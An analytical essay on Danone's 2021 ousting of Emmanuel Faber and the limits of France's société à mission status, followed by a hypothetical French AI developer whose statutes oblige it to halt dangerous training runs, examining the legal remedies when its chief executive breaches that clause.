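The board dismissed Faber without a vote at a shareholders' meeting. Artisan and Bluebell, which had asked for his removal, together held less than 6 per cent of the shares, and probably not much more than 3 per cent.

The two investors had too few votes to force the decision. They could not have amended the statutes or blocked an amendment, and they would have needed many other shareholders' support to remove a director. Cantale argues that for an activist campaign to succeed, the fund needs both poor performance and a disagreement inside the company that it can exploit. Danone had such a disagreement, and Bivona said it had helped to attract Bluebell.

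The directors nevertheless had to think about how other shareholders might vote. Danone's next annual meeting was due on 29 April, and French law lets shareholders dismiss directors at any general meeting, even if the question is not on the agenda. Cabanis, Landel, Barilla and another director, Serpil Timuray, needed re-election at that meeting, and Schnepp needed shareholders to confirm his appointment. No published account shows that this influenced how they voted on Faber's future on 14 March.

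All five directors were re-elected, and those votes were the closest shareholders came to a verdict on the dismissal. The agenda for the April meeting also included an item for discussion without a vote, which the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of investors, recorded in *Additional item on the agenda*. The item was a request for directors seeking re-election to give their views on Local First, climate policy, the separation of the two top posts and whether Danone should remain a société à mission. The supporting statement referred to a "governance crisis", leaks from the board and fundamental disagreements among the directors.

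### The rule that let the board act

In an SA, the board elects its chairman and appoints the chief executive. It can dismiss either at any time, without waiting for a term to end or for shareholders to meet.

Article L. 225-47 of the Commercial Code contains the rule on the chairman and cancels any clause in a company's statutes that says otherwise, so Danone could not have guaranteed its chairman's position even if all its shareholders had wanted to. Article L. 225-55 contains the rule on the chief executive. It lets a chief executive claim damages if the board had no good cause for the dismissal, unless the chief executive is also chairman. Faber held both posts, so he could not have claimed them.

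Courts do not reinstate a removed chairman or chief executive, but they can award damages if the board behaved abusively, for example by humiliating the person or refusing to let them respond first.

Unless a company's statutes require a larger majority, its board decides by a simple majority of the directors present or represented, and at least half of the board must attend. Danone had sixteen directors in December 2020. If all of them took part on 14 March, nine votes were enough to remove Faber.

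The board could remove Faber as chief executive, but only the shareholders could dismiss him as a director. He could have stayed on as an ordinary director until they did so or his term ended.

Danone's status as a société à mission changed none of these rules. Faber could have argued that he was pursuing the four objectives better than anyone else would, but the directors were free to disagree. Likewise, if the head of a listed French AI developer halted a training run to keep a promise in the statutes, the board could replace that person the same week with someone willing to restart it.

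### Why the mission committee had no part

The mission committee could only monitor and report, so it had no vote on the chairman or chief executive, and the board did not have to consult it before dismissing Faber. In its 15 March announcement, Danone thanked Faber for making the company a leader on sustainability and restated its belief in a "purpose-driven company", but did not mention the committee.

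Guido Barilla, whom the board had appointed to the mission committee in June 2020, could vote on Faber's future only because he was also a director. Emna Lahmer, a Danone employee who sat on the committee but not the board, had no vote. The board's two employee representatives, Frédéric Boutebba and Bettina Theissig, could vote because they were directors. France had required large companies to have employee representatives on their boards before it created the société à mission.

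Offerlé quotes Rose Marcario, the committee's first chair, who publicly predicted after the dismissal that stakeholder capitalism would win in spite of the greed of activist shareholders. She could criticise the decision, but the committee had no formal way to challenge it.

### What the investors said about sustainability

Neither investor publicly asked Danone to give up its mission. In their letter of 11 February, O'Keefe and Samra applauded "the steps the company has taken" towards becoming more environmentally sustainable and socially responsible. They called these efforts "leading edge" and complained that Danone's corporate governance was not. Artisan's letters of 26 February and 3 March concern sales, profits, the membership of the board and the choice of chief executive, and do not discuss sustainability.

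Francesco Trapani, a founder of Bluebell and former head of the jeweller Bulgari, and his colleague Nicolas Ceron said in *Le Monde* on 27 February that they wanted to invest in companies that cared about their environmental and social responsibility. They added that these goals do not prevent a company from being well managed ("ces objectifs n'empêchent pas de bien gérer l'entreprise", quoted by Offerlé). After the vote of 14 March, Bluebell said it was confident that Schnepp would restore profitable growth while "also keeping focus on sustainability", according to Das in *Danone Confirms Ousting Of Faber As Chairman And CEO After Activist Pressure*.

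Both investors had a tactical reason to speak well of the mission, because they needed the support of other shareholders, and almost all of those who voted in June 2020 had backed it. But their demands were consistent with what they said. They wanted a different chairman, a different chief executive and a pause in Local First, and Danone could grant all three without changing its statutes. Cantale also reads Bluebell's complaint as being about how Faber balanced sustainability against shareholder returns, not about sustainability itself. Danone kept its société à mission status after Faber left, though commentators disagree about how much that proves.

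## What the Danone case shows and does not show

Two days after Danone's board dismissed Faber, Thomas Legrand, a political commentator on the radio station France Inter, asked what was the point of passing laws such as PACTE if a few short-term shareholders could get rid of managers who had a different vision. His editorial is one of several press articles translated in the University of Montpellier's *Activist funds & « Entreprise à missions »*, a file for management students. Many commentators thought the same, and their argument runs like this:

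1. Parliament created the société à mission to protect a company's purpose from short-term investors.
2. At Danone, investors secured the removal of the chief executive who had championed that purpose.
3. The status therefore failed.

Legrand himself was more careful. He accepted that Faber had exasperated many of Danone's executives, and he suggested waiting to see whether Danone remained a société à mission. It was still one in September 2026.

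Danone's status as a société à mission did not keep Faber in office, but the company's purpose could still have outlasted him. His removal alone therefore does not show that the status failed to protect that purpose.

### What the status was supposed to protect

Blanche Segrestin, one of the Mines Paris researchers who devised the société à mission model, describes its origins in Mines Paris – PSL's *Interview with Blanche Segrestin*. After a financial crisis, her team asked how a company could write enforceable non-financial goals into its articles of association. *Purpose-oriented oversight* (Levillain, Segrestin and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the aim as anchoring and protecting social and environmental objectives.

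Levillain and colleagues also distinguish the société à mission from steward ownership, which keeps voting control with people or bodies committed to a company's purpose. If Danone had been steward-owned, its stewards could have used their majority of the votes to decide whether Faber stayed. A company that becomes a société à mission keeps its existing shareholders.

The critics still had some reason to expect more, because the researchers at Mines Paris had worried about impatient investors, and so had Notat and Senard. But Parliament gave the mission only one defence against such investors, the two-thirds vote needed to remove it from a company's statutes, and Bluebell and Artisan never asked for that vote.

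### Whether the investors objected to the purpose

The investors clearly helped to bring Faber down. It is much less clear that they did so because of the mission.

A commentary on Econlib, an economics website that favours free markets, argues that the investors were simply dissatisfied with Danone's performance. It suggests that, to take Faber's side, the press may have described them as enemies of stakeholder capitalism, the idea that a company should serve employees, suppliers and society as well as shareholders. It also argues that talk of stakeholders mostly helps managers escape their shareholders' control, because managers can use social goals to excuse a disappointing share price.

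Danone's results support the first part of this. According to FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO*, the company's 2017 targets were 4 to 5 per cent sales growth and a 16 per cent operating margin by 2020. It missed both. These were Danone's own targets, so investors could think Faber had failed without being hostile to the mission. The accusation that managers hide behind stakeholders fits Danone less well, because its status as a société à mission did not stop the board from dismissing Faber nine months after shareholders approved the mission.

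The Econlib commentary, however, quotes a *New York Times* report that some 99 per cent of shareholders approved the new status in June 2020, "but not Artisan Partners". This could suggest that Artisan disliked the mission from the start, but it can't have cast a large vote against it. Holders of 63.5 per cent of the capital took part, so a 3 per cent holding would have been nearly 5 per cent of the votes, and less than 1 per cent of the votes were against. Artisan must have abstained, stayed away or owned far fewer shares at the time, none of which amounts to open opposition.

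Bluebell came closest to criticising the purpose itself, complaining that under Faber, Danone "did not manage to strike the right balance between shareholder value creation and sustainability". The fund objected to how much weight Faber gave to sustainability, which an investor can do without wanting to abolish the mission. But a board can change a great deal by giving sustainability less weight, without amending the statutes.

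In an April 2021 article for *Alternatives économiques*, included in the Montpellier file, Franck Aggeri thought the directors were mainly rejecting how Faber ran the company. Colleagues considered him authoritarian and solitary, and two respected executives had recently left. Franck Riboud had advised him to give up one of his two posts, but Faber seems to have ignored him. The business school INSEAD, which wrote a teaching case on the affair, describes the board as increasingly dysfunctional and divided. Five professional investors, including the fund manager Phitrust, had put the discussion item on the agenda of the April 2021 meeting, and their account on the PRI website also blames weaknesses in the board.

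Bris, writing in The Conversation, a site for academic authors, accepts that Danone's shares had done badly but thinks the affair revealed the limits that markets and society place on stakeholder capitalism. He recalls a chief executive who told a conference that making his company greener would cut its margin by 3 per cent a year and its share price by 15 per cent, and that he would be fired. Bris blames governance rules that put shareholders first, and voters who elect politicians who leave those rules alone. He doesn't blame greedy funds, because most shares belong to pension and mutual funds with long horizons, and an investor who wants to sell an artificially inflated share has to find someone foolish enough to buy it. He concludes that a company that wants a higher purpose than profit must attract shareholders who are willing to lose money for it, or find a business model that makes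 sustainability profitable.

Bris is right that shareholders held the power at Danone, but he is less accurate about the board's duty, because no French rule obliged it to put their returns first or to dismiss Faber. His comparison of share prices also weakens the investors' case, because Danone did only slightly worse than Unilever. Between July 2018 and March 2021, Nestlé rose 32 per cent after an activist fund pressed it to change its strategy, while Unilever rose 3 per cent and Danone fell 2 per cent.

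Georg Wernicke, a strategy professor at HEC Paris, argued in *Le Monde* nine days after the dismissal that a prominent commitment to sustainability might also attract investors who want to cut it. He cited an American study of campaigns by 506 activist investors, which found that some see spending on social responsibility as a sign that a company is not maximising its short-term value. If he is right, a listed company that registers as a société à mission may be making itself more likely to be targeted by activists. At Danone, though, Bluebell said it had first noticed discontent on the board.

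### Text, policy and person

Most of the disagreement about Danone comes from treating three forms of protection as one: keeping a text in the statutes, keeping the company's spending and decisions in line with that text, and keeping a particular manager in charge.

The text of the mission has the strongest legal protection. In another *Le Monde* article of March 2021, also in the Montpellier file, Jérémy Lévêque and Blanche Segrestin wrote that it is easier to oust a leader than to abandon a mission, because abandoning it takes a two-thirds vote. They added that the real test of the status would begin when Danone's new managers proposed a strategy.

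*How ousted boss Emmanuel Faber future-proofed Danone's mission* (2021), an article in the social enterprise magazine Pioneers Post, is more confident. It argues that a change of leader does not change the company, that the legal status will make it difficult for new executives to change course on sustainability, and that writing a purpose into a company's constitution protects it from investors with bad intentions. This is the most direct reply to the critics, but it assumes too quickly that the statutes will determine policy. New executives cannot rewrite the statutes by themselves, but they can set budgets, choose targets and decide which products to promote, mostly without a shareholder vote.

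A company's policy also depends on who runs it. Wernicke and two colleagues studied 1,199 chief executives at 819 American companies and attributed nearly 30 per cent of the variation in a company's environmental actions to its chief executive. On that estimate, replacing Faber could have changed Danone's conduct considerably without anyone amending its statutes, though most of the variation had other causes.

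The critics and the defenders therefore made different predictions. If the investors had wanted to end the mission, Danone's new managers should have wound it down after Faber left. If the investors had wanted better results or a different leader, the mission could continue.

### The mission committee since 2021

On 29 April 2021, six weeks after the dismissal, the mission committee presented its first annual report to Danone's shareholders. Pascal Lamy, who had by then replaced Rose Marcario as the committee's chair, said the report "shows how much work we have ahead of us" (Danone, 2021). Danone reports that holders of 64 per cent of the capital took part in the meeting and approved every resolution. Ron Oswald joined the committee in May. He had led the international food workers' federation that wrote to the board in Danone's defence in February.

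According to Petit, the committee found in its reports for the next two years that Danone had met or exceeded the goals it set in 2020. The committee advised the company to raise some of them, especially those for the most vulnerable people in its supply chain. The model's designers hoped for this kind of challenge, but one would also expect it if the original goals had been too easy. *How Danone Is Rebuilding Food Sustainability Around Health, Farmers and Nature* (One Stop ESG, 2026), published on a site that sells sustainability services, reports that the committee's latest review, published in April 2026, found that Danone had met or exceeded most of its objectives for 2023 to 2025. This implies that Danone missed some, and there is no sign that the company or its managers faced any consequences.

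The committee has become smaller. It had ten members in June 2020, eight on Danone's website in November 2025 and seven in September 2026, according to Danone. Lamy is still there, but Burrow, Okonjo-Iweala, Shah, Marcario, Barilla and Lahmer have all left, so at least six of the original ten have gone. The other current members are:

- Arancha González, a former Spanish foreign minister;
- Lise Kingo, an independent director of Danone who chairs the board's committee on social responsibility;
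- Hiromichi Mizuno, a board member of the PRI;
- Ron Oswald;
- Gabriela Ramos, of UNESCO;
- Rebecca Stratton, a Danone employee.

Kingo's double role lets her take the committee's concerns straight to the board, but it also means she monitors policies she has helped to supervise as a director.

The verifier's conclusions are harder to find than the committee's. Danone registered in mid-2020, so under the normal timetable it should have had a first opinion by early 2022 and at least two more by early 2026. Danone says on its website that it has appointed an independent third party to verify that it carries out its mission, and that an independent third party also checks the committee's report at least every two years. The page offers the report for download but does not name the verifier or give its conclusions. The opinion may be attached to the report, as the law requires. Petit and One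 Stop ESG both describe Danone's progress favourably, but they cite the committee and not the verifier.

The favourable findings therefore come mainly from a committee whose first members Danone's board appointed. Planet Tracker (2022), a financial think tank, published an outside assessment twenty months after Faber's removal, but it covered only climate. It found that Danone's investment in cutting emissions put the company on track to align with a 1.5-degree warming path by 2030. Managers' bonuses depended partly on environmental measures, which could add 20 per cent to their fixed pay. But Planet Tracker criticised Danone for having no roadmap to net zero, which made its ambitions hard for outsiders to assess.

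### The same objectives with different targets

Antoine de Saint-Affrique, the new chief executive, presented his strategy, Renew Danone, in March 2022. Danone says the strategy aims to reconnect the company with a "sustainably profitable growth model" and align purpose and performance more closely. This sounds like a correction of Faber's emphasis. Lévêque and Segrestin had expected the real test to start at this point.

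Danone's website still lists the same four objectives, on health, the planet's resources, employees and inclusive growth, with small changes in wording. An early version, on the site of Danone's German business, linked the objective on employees to "One Person, One Voice, One Share", a programme that gave staff a share in the company and a say in its decisions. The present version doesn't name the programme. In November 2025 the same objective referred to people who "shape the futures", and by September 2026 it again used the 2020 phrase, "create new futures". Shareholders did not have to approve these changes to the website.

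Danone changed the targets under the objectives much more. In 2023 it reorganised its sustainability plans into a programme called the Danone Impact Journey, and in March 2026 it started a second phase that runs to 2030. Notes to the new targets explain several adjustments:

- The 2030 target for one measure of healthy products is lower than the level Danone had already reached in 2025. Danone explains that it wants to preserve a strong performance.
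- Danone narrowed the target for regenerative agriculture, meaning farming that restores soil and water, to ingredients with a particular climate, water or biodiversity risk. They are fresh milk, almonds, soya beans, strawberries and sugar beet, and only those that it buys directly from farmers or from suppliers who work with them.
- It widened the target on deforestation, which had covered paper, palm, soya and cocoa, to include coffee, soybean oil and beef.
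- It restarted its count of screenings for iron deficiency at zero. Danone carried out 3.1 million in 2025, and One Stop ESG reports a target of 14 million for 2026 to 2030. If both figures count the same thing, the company could meet the target by doing slightly fewer each year than it did in 2025.
- It will leave American data out of its reports on one of the indicators for people and communities.

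One of these changes clearly makes the targets stricter, and at least two make them easier to meet. None of them breaks the rules, because a société à mission can revise its operational targets without amending its statutes. Comparing only the 2020 and 2026 statutes would therefore reveal none of these changes.

Danone also kept commitments that it could have dropped quietly. In 2015 Faber set a goal of having every part of the group certified as a B Corp by 2025. B Corp is a private label for companies that meet social and environmental standards, and is unrelated to the French status. When Petit wrote in 2023, certified businesses accounted for 70 per cent of Danone's sales. Danone (2026) announced in its annual results that it had obtained certification worldwide. One Stop ESG reports that methane emissions from Danone's milk supply fell by 25 per cent between 2020 and the end of 2024,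 against a target of 30 per cent by 2030.

Local First, the reorganisation that Artisan had wanted the board to delay or cancel, outlasted Faber too. Saint-Affrique announced that the company had fully implemented the plan in 2022 (Danone, 2023). According to Danone, it completed the renewal of its board in 2023, and the new board included specialists in consumer goods, as Artisan had wanted. The investors got the leadership changes they wanted, but much of the policy they had criticised went ahead.

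### Results under the new management

If Faber's devotion to the mission had been holding Danone back, its results should have improved after he left, and they did in part. Danone (2026) reports that sales grew by 4.5 per cent in 2025, excluding currency movements and acquisitions, compared with an average of 3.1 per cent a year between 2014 and 2019. Shareholders received a dividend of €2.25 a share, up from the €2.10 they approved in June 2020.

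The operating margin, the investors' main complaint, has not recovered. Danone's *2025 Full-Year Results* (2026) gives a recurring margin of 13.4 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2024 but below the 14 per cent of 2020 and the 15 per cent that Danone had promised to exceed by 2022. Operating income after exceptional items fell by 13 per cent in 2025 because those items cost €725 million.

Other factors confound the comparison. Petit mentions the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and inflation, which affected the whole food industry, and Danone's managers chose to put some of their gains into new products and marketing. Columbia Business School, introducing a teaching case about Danone, gives both sides of the argument about its poor results. Some people attributed them to market conditions unrelated to social and environmental spending, while the activists "had a point" about how heavily Faber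 had committed himself to that spending. Even so, five years on, Danone has kept the mission and still has a lower margin than under Faber, which fits the first explanation better and weakens the claim that the mission explained the low margins.

### Whether the status deserves the credit

Researchers who have studied the affair mostly defend the société à mission. *The emergence of multipolar corporate governance*, by Levillain, Hatchuel and colleagues, draws on interviews with members of the mission committee and of management, including Lamy and Faber. It concludes that the committee kept Danone committed to its mission through the crisis, began to act as a check on board decisions that affected the mission, and suggested a new way of holding the company to account. It sees this as the beginning of a "multipolar" system, in which people not elected by shareholders help monitor a company.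 *Governing the profit-with purpose corporation*, a journal article also based on interviews, treats Danone as a stress test and finds the legal status robust.

Both studies deserve attention because few others have interviewed the participants. But the group at Mines Paris helped invent the status, and Lamy and Faber had reasons to think well of it. The claim that the committee checks the board also needs qualifying, because the directors did not have to consult it about their most important decision of 2021, to dismiss the chief executive. Levillain and colleagues must therefore mean checks on other decisions, unless they think the choice of chief executive doesn't affect the mission, which is hard to believe in Danone's case. They themselves ask whether such a committee would withstand conflicts of interest and greenwashing (false or exaggerated environmental claims).

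Petit argues that the status allowed Danone to protect itself and to find a compromise between its shareholders' demands and its mission, though she warns that one example cannot support a general conclusion. Her evidence is that Danone kept the status, the mission and the B Corp goal. But neither fund had demanded that Danone give up any of these, so keeping them doesn't show that the status protected the company.

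A simpler explanation for the mission's survival is also possible, since it was much older than the PACTE law. An anonymous executive quoted by Aggeri said that the mission came out of Danone's fifty-year history and would continue afterwards. Customers, employees and many investors had grown used to it, and the B Corp goal that the new managers met was set five years before Danone became a société à mission. The managers may have kept the mission because the law made it awkward to drop, or because they wanted to. Telling these explanations apart would require a similar company that lost its chief executive in the same way but had not registered, and nobody has found a close match.

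The société à mission status did not protect Danone's chief executive from removal in 2021. The events of that year were only a weak test of whether the status protects a company's policies, because the new managers changed targets but had no strong reason to abandon the mission. They hardly tested whether it protects the text of the mission in the statutes. No shareholder is known to have proposed removing that text. The closest anyone came was a request in April 2021 for the directors' opinions on the matter, which did not lead to a vote.

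### What one company cannot settle

Danone is a single, unusual case. It had an old social tradition, a divided board, a chief executive who controlled no block of votes, and a purpose that helps sell its products. A listed company with a newer or less profitable mission might have dropped it after a similar campaign. Danone also removed its chief executive only nine months after adopting the status, before its mission committee had presented a report to shareholders.

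Neither the investors nor Danone's critics pointed to an objective that the company had openly breached, which would have been difficult because the objectives are so general. The statutes don't promise to preserve employment, so even the decision to cut 2,000 jobs did not clearly breach the objective of "inclusive growth". Since nobody took the company to court, the affair doesn't show how a judge would treat a broken mission.

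The most important gap is that none of the four objectives required Danone to give up a profitable activity. The company could sell healthier yoghurt, use less plastic and support farmers while staying in all its main markets, and investors could see much of this as good for business. Orvanne's promise to remove harmful solvents from its best-selling varnish would have been a harder test, because keeping the promise would have visibly cost shareholders money. An AI developer that had promised to halt a valuable training run would face an even harder test, because far more money would be at stake and it would have to decide at once. Danone's directors never had to choose between an objective in the statutes and a large, immediate profit, so we can't tell from their conduct which they would have chosen.

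## A stop obligation written into French statutes

Tessonne is a hypothetical French AI developer with 300 employees. Its founders worry that one of its models could eventually help an amateur make a biological weapon, and they want a promise to stop that will outlast them. In 2027 they register Tessonne, an SAS, as a société à mission with this objective in its statutes: "The company will halt the training of any model that crosses the danger threshold in article 5, and will resume only when an outside evaluator has cleared the model." Article 5 specifies the tests and the score that counts as crossing the threshold.

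This is far more precise than anything in Danone's statutes, because it specifies the condition, the activity that has to stop and who decides when it can restart. In October 2028 a model crosses the threshold during training, and Tessonne's chief executive tells the engineers to continue.

### Whether the clause is a "social and environmental" objective

Article L. 210-10 of the Commercial Code requires "social and environmental objectives", in French Business Law's translation. Read literally, this could exclude a purely social objective, but official guidance treats the two as alternatives. Service-Public's *Business-to-Mission Status* describes the aim of a société à mission as contributing positively "to business or the environment". "Business" seems to be a mistranslation of *société*, which can mean either a company or society at large. Cairn.info, a platform for French academic publishing,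 words the same definition better, as "a positive contribution to society or the environment".

The word *social* may also be too narrow, because French companies often use it for relations with their employees and *sociétal* for everything wider. But Danone registered with a public health objective, and preventing a biological attack is at least as social an aim.

It is less clear that a prohibition can be an objective. The law describes something that a company pursues in the course of its business, and Tessonne's clause might go unused for years. Even without a halt to examine, a verifier could check that Tessonne tests every model and that somebody has the authority to stop a run. The founders could make this explicit by adding a second objective, to test every model against article 5 during training. They should not replace the halt with a general aim such as "protecting the public",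 because a verifier could then decide that Tessonne had protected the public well enough while it continued training.

The registrar would probably accept the clause. If a competitor later persuaded a court that the clause was not a real objective, Tessonne could lose its title, but the clause would stay in the statutes. How the clause is classified therefore affects whether the mission committee and the verifier monitor it, but not whether it binds the managers.

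The founders also have to decide which document should contain the threshold. Managers can change tests in an internal document, but only shareholders can change tests in the statutes, and tests of AI models go out of date quickly. One solution is to let managers make the threshold stricter on their own and require a shareholder vote to relax it.

### The breach under the ordinary status

Suppose the training run lasts just under sixteen weeks and the law's normal timetable applies. Tessonne's committee meets every three months, and its verifier gave its first opinion shortly before the eighteen-month deadline that Service-Public describes.

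| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The companies register publishes Tessonne's status |
| 30 June 2028 | The verifier gives its first opinion, which is positive |
| 4 September 2028 | Training of the new model begins |
| 16 October 2028 | The model crosses the threshold and training continues |
| 11 December 2028 | The mission committee asks for the test results and learns of the breach |
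| 22 December 2028 | Training ends |
| 5 February 2029 | Tessonne releases the model |
| June 2029 | The committee reports to the shareholders |
| June 2030 | The verifier gives its second opinion |
| July 2030 | A judge can order Tessonne to drop the title |

The committee learns of the breach eight weeks late because the law allows it to request documents but does not require managers to volunteer them. By then the run has eleven days left, and the committee could not have stopped it even if it had known earlier.

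The committee's report goes to the meeting that approves the accounts. An SA has to hold that meeting within six months of the end of its financial year. Olivier (2026), in *Actualités de la SAS*, notes that the Cour de cassation confirmed in January 2026 that this deadline does not apply to an SAS with several shareholders. The statutes of such an SAS can set the date, and if they set none, the committee might not report until well after June.

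The verifier's second opinion is due twenty months after the breach. It should be negative, because the duty to halt is all or nothing and Tessonne did not halt. But the rules require the verifier to consider results at the end of the period. If an outside evaluator had examined the model in 2029 and found it safe, Tessonne would have no uncleared model by June 2030. A lenient verifier might then treat the objective as met, even though the company had trained and sold the model before seeking clearance.

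Even after a negative opinion, the judge could only take away the company's société à mission title. The model would have been on sale for seventeen months, and the order would not affect it.

Article L. 210-11 offers one quicker route, because it also applies when a company no longer meets one of the conditions for the status, and giving the committee the documents it needs is part of those conditions. If Tessonne's managers had refused to hand over the test results in December 2028, an interested person who found out could have gone to court within weeks. This creates an odd incentive, because hiding the evidence can lose the company its title straight away, whereas admitting the breach lets it keep the title until the verifier reports in 2030.

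Careful founders could shorten the calendar, because the law sets only minimum requirements for monitoring. Tessonne's statutes could oblige managers to send every test result to the committee within a day and have the verifier give an extra opinion within two weeks of a crossing. Article L. 210-11 does not limit the verifier's opinion to the scheduled ones, so an extra opinion would probably count. Someone could then apply to the court in early November 2028, with about seven weeks of training left. Tessonne might still decide that a model worth hundreds of millions of euros matters more than the title, whose main benefit, according to Service-Public, is to highlight the altruistic side of the business.

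### The breach in an SAS that makes such decisions void

As an SAS, Tessonne can also adopt a nullity clause, which the 2025 reform allows. Suppose its founders add: "Any decision to start or continue training in breach of this objective is void."

The Ministère de la Justice's final text allows such a clause to cover decisions that breach "the rules" the statutes have established. On that wording, a rule about what the company may do, such as a ban on training a dangerous model, should qualify. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on legislation, had recommended a narrower power in its *Note sur la simplification du régime des nullités en droit des sociétés* (2024). It would have limited these clauses to rules on how an SAS adopts decisions and who sits on its management bodies, which would have excluded a training ban.

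#### Whether carrying on is a decision

A court can annul a company decision (*décision sociale*). The Conseil d'État, which recommended the term, explained that it would cover unilateral acts by a company's organs but not acts that decide nothing. The earlier case law on the SAS was narrower. According to the Greffe du tribunal de commerce de Paris (2023), the registry of the Paris commercial court, it concerned decisions that the statutes reserve to the shareholders collectively. It therefore did not cover a chief executive's decision, but the new rule seems to.

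If Tessonne's chief executive signed an instruction on 16 October to continue the run, a claimant could ask a court to annul it. But if she did nothing and the computers kept running, Tessonne could argue that nobody had taken a decision. The founders can address this by providing in the statutes that permission to train a model expires when the model crosses the threshold, and that only a signed decision by the chief executive can renew it. To continue the run, she would then have to either sign a decision that a court can annul or proceed without authority.

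Annulment would remove the legal basis for continuing, but it would not itself shut down the computers. The claimant would also need a court order to stop, preferably with a daily penalty.

#### Who has suffered harm

A claimant must show harm to the interest that the broken rule protects. Tessonne's clause protects the public, and as of October 2028 no member of the public has been harmed. Shareholders have suffered no obvious harm either, because the model may make their shares more valuable.

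The best remedy is to state in the clause that it also protects shareholders from the liability, loss of reputation and loss of their investment that a catastrophe would cause. An investor who bought shares because of the promise would then have a more plausible claim. A judge could still object that these losses are only risks.

Hiez (2025), in *Les incidences en droit coopératif de la réforme des nullités*, criticises requirements like this harm condition. He argues that a rule deters less when breaking it does not automatically lead to annulment, and that the difficulty of obtaining annulment will discourage stakeholders from helping to supervise companies. The Conseil d'État had not thought it necessary to write the harm condition into the Code, since judges already considered harm when deciding who could sue, but the government included it anyway.

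Lawyers also disagree about whether this condition and the two that go with it apply to SAS clauses. Hiez reports that the law professor Caroline Coupet considers the point open to interpretation. ANSA thinks the conditions apply, and it probably has the better argument, because the new SAS article refers to a range of Civil Code provisions that includes all three.

#### Whether the breach changed the decision

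This condition should be the easiest to meet, because a chief executive who had respected the ban could not have decided to continue. A weaker clause that only required her to consult the shareholders first might not meet it, as the outcome of the *Larzul* dispute suggests.

According to CREDA's *Annulation de délibérations de SAS* (2026), FDG, a minority shareholder of Larzul, sued because the majority shareholder had taken decisions without it since 2012. An appeal court annulled fourteen of them. In February 2026 the Cour de cassation, applying the old law, overturned those annulments because FDG had too few votes to change the ordinary decisions and had supported the others when the shareholders voted on them again in 2022. If most of Tessonne's shareholders wanted the run to continue, a court could use the same reasoning to excuse a failure to consult them.

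#### Whether the consequences would be excessive

The judge must compare the damage that annulment would do to the company with the damage to the interest that the claimant defends. The company's losses can be very large. At an Assemblée nationale hearing on 12 May 2026, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, said his company was spending €1 billion on research and development that year and hoped to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of it (*Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). If a company of that size had to scrap its newest model, it could lose much of a year's work.

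But Tessonne's clause does not require it to scrap anything. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from them, so a halt in October 2028 would only leave Tessonne's computers idle and delay training until the evaluator had finished. A claimant could reasonably argue that this burden is not excessive when the alternative is an untested model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

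The argument gets weaker every month, because the judge considers the consequences as they stand on the day of the judgment. By 2030, annulment might mean taking away a product that thousands of customers use. The danger would also be harder to prove if the model had been on sale for a year without a disaster.

If the judge annulled the decision, Tessonne might ask for time to finish the run. The law allows a court to postpone the effects of an annulment, but on Hiez's reading, it could not postpone effects that fall after the claimant started proceedings.

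#### Time and repair

The claimant has two years to sue, until October 2030, but a judgment on the merits is very unlikely to arrive during a sixteen-week run. In *Larzul*, an extreme example of delay, the Cour de cassation's last ruling came more than 21 years after the events that started the dispute.

Tessonne can also end the case by removing the ground for annulment before the first court rules on the merits. Larzul's shareholders voted again on the disputed decisions in 2022, but this came too late to block the claim because the first court had already ruled. Tessonne could obtain the evaluator's clearance, so that the check the clause requires would at least take place. Or its shareholders could amend the statutes, and the chief executive could then take the same decision again. It is unclear whether this would repair the original breach, but the new decision would be valid.

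### Urgent proceedings

The ordinary urgent procedure, *référé*, could be fast enough to produce an order while a training run is still under way. Under article 873 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the president of a commercial court can act to prevent imminent damage, stop clearly unlawful disturbances, and order a company to perform an obligation whose existence it cannot seriously dispute. A hearing can take place within weeks, or within days in an extreme case.

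Imminent damage is the obvious ground for an association that campaigns on AI safety, but it is difficult to argue while the model is still in Tessonne's data centre, because the company can reply that nobody is about to suffer harm. The argument would be stronger once Tessonne announced a release date.

The clause would help here because the claimant could show that Tessonne itself chose the tests and the score, and wrote that it would not train a model beyond that point without outside clearance. The dispute would then be mainly about whether the model reached the score. Without the clause, the judge would have to decide in a few days, on the basis of conflicting experts, how dangerous the model is. The threshold is better defined by named tests, since Tessonne could argue for months about a phrase like "unacceptable risk".

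A shareholder could add that the breach is a clearly unlawful disturbance. In an ordinary société à mission, Tessonne would answer that the Civil Code does not make decisions void for breaching the statutes. That answer is not conclusive, because an act can be unlawful without being void, but it would give a cautious judge a reason to refuse. In an SAS with the nullity clause, the decision is void under the statutes, and the shareholder could ask the president of the court to suspend it until the main case is decided.

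The nullity clause might therefore be more useful in support of an urgent order than in the main case. A two-month suspension in November 2028 would matter more than an annulment in 2031. This argument is not established law, however, and there appears to be no French ruling that suspends an AI training run, or enforces a mission, in this way.

The claimant would also have to know about the breach. Mission committee members and employees are the people most likely to find out, but they may be bound by confidentiality. French whistleblower law protects some disclosures about threats to the public interest, though the conditions are stricter for anyone who goes straight to the press. Under article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure, someone with a legitimate reason can ask a judge to secure evidence before any trial, but they would need some idea of what to look for.

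### New managers and new statutes

Suppose Tessonne's chief executive keeps the promise and halts the run on 16 October 2028. Her investors have paid for computers that are now idle, and a rival is about to release its own model.

If Tessonne were an SA, the board could dismiss her that week, as Danone's board dismissed Faber. The investors could complain about her judgment without attacking the mission, appoint someone who reads the test results differently and restart the run.

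An SAS can protect its chief executive better, because its statutes determine how she can lose her job. Olivier reports that on 9 July 2025 the Cour de cassation held that shareholders may add to such rules but may not depart from them, even unanimously, without formally amending the statutes. Tessonne's founders could therefore provide that nobody may dismiss the chief executive for halting a run under the clause, a guarantee that an SA could not give its chairman.

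The investors would then try to amend the statutes. In an SA they would need two-thirds of the votes cast, and a private company could hold the meeting after about two weeks' notice. An SAS can make the clause harder to change by requiring unanimity or the consent of a particular shareholder. Such a provision would be hard to defeat once in place, but investors can refuse to fund a company that has one, and a developer that needs hundreds of millions of euros is in a weak position to insist on it. Olivier warns that majority shareholders may distrust even an ordinary nullity clause, because a minority could use it to block decisions.

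Tessonne's founders could also ask investors to sign a separate agreement not to vote against the clause. In March 2026 the Cour de cassation held that a shareholders' agreement with no end date normally lasts for the rest of the company's life and that no party can end it alone. But an agreement binds only the people who sign it, so someone who buys shares later is not bound unless the seller makes them sign.

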